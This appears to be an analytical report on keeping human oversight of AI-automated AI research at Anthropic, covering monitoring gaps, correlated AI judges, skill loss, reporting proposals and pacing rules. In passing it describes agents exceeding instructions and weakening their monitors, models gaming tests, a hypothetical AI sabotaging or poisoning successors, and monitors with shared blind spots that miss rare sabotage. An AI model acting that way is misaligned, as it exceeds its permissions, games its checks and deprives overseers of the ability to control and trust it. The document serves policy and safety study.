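Anthropic put the coverage of its agent monitoring at 100%, but that figure is only as good as the company's list of what needs monitoring, as a failure in a different safeguard showed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, the filters didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had introduced them in May 2025 to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. About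 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the problem, so for almost a year the lack of alerts couldn't show whether anyone was misusing the models.

#### AI as the source of evidence about AI

Claude also judges whether coding sessions succeeded and rates how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads, so these measures could all go wrong together. Suppose Claude tends to overlook one kind of statistical mistake. An agent makes the mistake, the monitor finds nothing unusual, and the judge counts the session as a success. Staff would then have three favourable readings that all resulted from the same weakness in Claude.

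Using another company's model as a second judge would help, as 박정환 suggests, provided that the two models don't have the same weaknesses. People can also check random samples, which works well for common problems. A human audit of 400 randomly chosen sessions could estimate Claude's success rate to within about five percentage points. But if one session in 10,000 contained deliberate sabotage, a sample of 400 would have a 96% chance of containing none. To catch rare and serious behaviour, people have to rely on AI to flag sessions for them to check, so its detection rate matters a lot.

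### Losing skill and context

Reviewing code requires understanding it, and people have traditionally learned to understand code by writing it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomized experiment on how AI assistance affects this learning. They had 52 mostly junior programmers complete coding tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

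The group with AI averaged 50% on questions testing their understanding, and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the part of programming closest to overseeing an agent's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who mostly handed the work over to it scored below 40%, while those who asked for explanations or questioned the AI about its code scored 65% or more. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to these styles, so the higher scores may partly reflect greater motivation.

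The experiment covered a single short session with an unfamiliar tool, so it doesn't show whether experienced researchers will forget how to debug. Researchers also may not need to know every library that agents use. The next generation of reviewers is a greater worry. A company whose junior staff delegate to AI from their first day could find in a few years that it has nobody to replace the senior people who learned without it.

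People can lose track of their work faster than they lose the skill to do it. One employee told Anthropic that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This person may program as well as ever, but someone who hasn't followed the work can't easily tell whether an agent's explanation of a failure is right, and has to ask the agent.

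Colleagues used to spread some of this knowledge by asking each other for help, because when two people fix a script together, both know afterwards how it works. A third Anthropic employee regretted that each question asked of Claude was a missed chance to work with another person.

### Flaws that pass to the next model

A model that helps build its successor can pass on its faults. Suppose a model tends to satisfy tests without doing what the tests are meant to measure. If it also writes training tasks and scoring code for the next model, some of those tasks may reward the same behavior. Chan and colleagues also worry about an AI with aims of its own that deliberately "poisons" the development of its successors.

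Today's models have faults they could pass on. In several incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions or weakened the monitoring meant to restrain them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude also took unintended actions, and that those the company had identified had minimal real-world impact.

Whether such faults build up over many generations depends on how many of them people catch. As a rough illustration, let $q_n$ be how often the $n$-th model misbehaves. Without any checks, the rate would be multiplied by $k$ in each generation, and the company finds and removes a share $c$ of the problems:

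$$q_{n+1} = k\,(1-c)\,q_n$$

With $k = 1.5$, a company has to catch at least a third of the problems to keep the rate from rising. After ten generations, the rate falls to about a third of its original level if the company catches 40% of them, but rises to about six times that level if it catches 20%. Shorter rounds make it harder to catch enough, because there is less time to find problems in each model before it starts work on the next.

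Nobody knows the value of $k$, and it could be below 1. Anthropic thinks well-behaved models might discover better ways to align their successors, or be wise enough to halt development if they can't. It also thinks today's rare misbehaviour might become more frequent and less understood with each generation, until people lose control. It adds that people might fail to build the tools to tell which is happening.

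### How AI can strengthen oversight

People never read everything in the past either, but an AI company can store every transcript of an agent's work and search them all later, which no employer could do with the thoughts and conversations of human researchers. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a search for security tests in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. The search found four. At a minute per transcript, one person working full-time would have needed about 4,000 years to read them all.

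Stored records also allowed an investigation of the contractor platforms. Claude scanned the old conversations, and people read 62 that it had marked as high-risk. They found no misuse that gave attackers practical help. In both cases, though, the search came after the event. Such a search can prevent a repeat but can't undo harm, and the searchers have to know what they are looking for.

AI can also test safeguards more thoroughly than people do. Anthropic used to rely partly on a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders to find ways around its filters. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many serious weaknesses as the bounty's hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system. Anthropic assessed this result itself,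 but attacking a filter is a good task for AI because it is usually clear whether an attack succeeded, while there is no such test for whether a model's goals are acceptable.

If AI speeds up safety research as much as other AI research, oversight could keep pace with the models. The agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment were working on a safety problem. How much this helps depends partly on how much compute safety research receives. In one week of July 2026, it used 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute. Its share of the compute for AI-led research was 12%, according to 박정환. These figures imply that the AI-led share of compute was about twice as high in safety research as in other research.

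That is modestly encouraging, since it suggests that safety researchers are no slower than their colleagues to hand work to AI. But 6% is a small share, and a single week may not be typical. The number also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety research, and some useful safety work needs few chips. A fixed share would still give safety more compute every year, although the models would also be growing more capable.

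### Proposals for keeping people in control

#### Standard reporting

Outsiders can't respond to a speedup they don't know about. In March 2026, Chan and another group of colleagues proposed metrics companies could track, including how researchers spend their time, how research spending divides between people and capital such as chips, and how often AI subverts its instructions. In the September paper, Chan and colleagues go further and ask policymakers to consider requiring companies to report to governments and outside auditors.

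Their list covers what limits the pace of research, how much of the research AI does, and how people oversee it. Companies would explain how they decide to give AI a larger internal role, where they use it in high-stakes research decisions, and what incidents have occurred. This reporting would help most with evidence that AI produces about itself, because auditors could compare figures across companies and recalculate some of them.

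One objection is that the easiest things to report may not be very informative. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see good evidence that research automation is advancing quickly, but think its effect on the pace of progress is less clear. This is a reason to also report the pace of progress and compute use, as Chan and colleagues propose.

Secrecy is the harder problem. Anthropic said the details it removed from METR's assessment could have helped competitors, so requiring full publication might speed up the whole industry. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid this, but the public would then have to trust the regulator's interpretation of them.

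Compute may be the best place to start. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. An auditor could reclassify a random sample of jobs and check whether the reported share of compute used for safety is accurate.

#### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can ask questions that no standard form includes, and can have much more access than an outside reviewer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to go on when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. Still, a reviewer who needs a company's permission to publish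 may hesitate to criticize it harshly.

Anthropic has since begun working with the embedded evaluators it promised. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require something similar, and compare it with the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at power plants. Such evaluators could help when staff have lost track of the work or when nobody outside can check the measures. They could also plant test cases to find out how much the monitors miss.

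The main weakness is that evaluators, like everyone else, have too much material to read. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people at Anthropic, which runs tens of thousands of agents. Evaluators will need AI to search the records, and if they use the company's own model, they may miss the same problems it does. They should probably use models from several developers and limit their own reading to random samples and the most serious cases.

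It is also difficult to keep evaluators independent. An evaluator who can see everything but publish little can do little beyond warning the company, which may already know about the problem. Under its agreement, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. A legal right to inform a regulator would protect independence better, because the company couldn't withdraw it after a bad review.

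#### Law on internal use

Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which figures companies must report. They cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company could meet its public-release duties after it had already used the model for months to help build a successor.

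Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to close the gap. Independent evaluators could test a model before a company uses it internally, and some automated research could be confined to isolated networks. Testing before internal use would give people a chance to catch a flaw before it reaches the next model. It would also be a much greater burden than testing before release, because companies produce many internal versions, most of which never become products. The rules would need a threshold based on how capable a system is at AI research, and choosing one involves difficult trade-offs.

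A badly designed federal law could also reduce oversight if it overrides state laws without requiring enough in their place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing.

#### Slowing the loop down

Reporting and inspection help people see problems, but people also need time to deal with them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could catch up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support international efforts to develop ways to pace automated AI research.

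In November, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version, under which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the delay could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Parekh (*AI*, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the legal wait to be 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

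At today's pace, a 14-day wait delays a company only slightly, because researchers keep using the old model in the meantime. If a new model makes research 20% faster, waiting 14 days to use it puts the company a little over two days behind. Waiting 60 to 90 days puts it 10 to 15 days behind. The rule would matter much more if rounds became very short. With a 14-day wait in every round, a company could complete at most 26 rounds a year, however good its AI became. In Ord's analysis, a minimum round length like this is enough to rule out a vertical asymptote.

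The wait is therefore more useful for guarding against a runaway loop than for slowing the present one. It also gives staff time to look for flaws before a model works on its successor, though two weeks is short for finding a subtle one. The six-week training delay is similarly limited, because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and may eventually train a better model than the one they postponed.

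The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes pacing that starts only when there is evidence of danger. It would have policymakers specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, or making research automation safer. The company could keep earning money from its chips while it slowed the risky work, which makes this easier to accept than a general halt.

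The scheme depends on people agreeing that a company has crossed a threshold. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold when the company said it hadn't, even though both had access to Anthropic's internal data. A legal threshold would need a simpler measurement, or an official with the authority to decide cases where the evidence is unclear.

Competition is the main objection to any voluntary slowdown. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's September appeal with METR's findings about his own company's pace. Anthropic addressed its pace a few weeks after that report with the waiting period and the training delay, but its rivals have no obligation to follow.

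Since mid-2026, Anthropic has supported a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop under the same conditions and can check on each other. They would have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic considers this harder than arms control because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses chips that have many other purposes. A company that cheated could also take the lead. Compute is easy to audit when a company opens its records, but such an audit would miss an undeclared data centre.

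In his November essay, Amodei is less favourable to a pause than Anthropic was in its earlier statement. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and supports a slower pace instead. The two positions are compatible if the conditions for a pause never arise. If they did arise, Anthropic's support would be less certain than its statement suggests.

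Governments could also abuse their power over the pace of AI development. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly written rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. This would delay the benefits of AI and concentrate control of the most capable systems, which oversight is supposed to prevent. Published criteria and review by more than one body would make such abuse harder, but they would also slow the government's response, and Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to move faster than normal policymaking. They therefore want governments to settle the rules beforehand.
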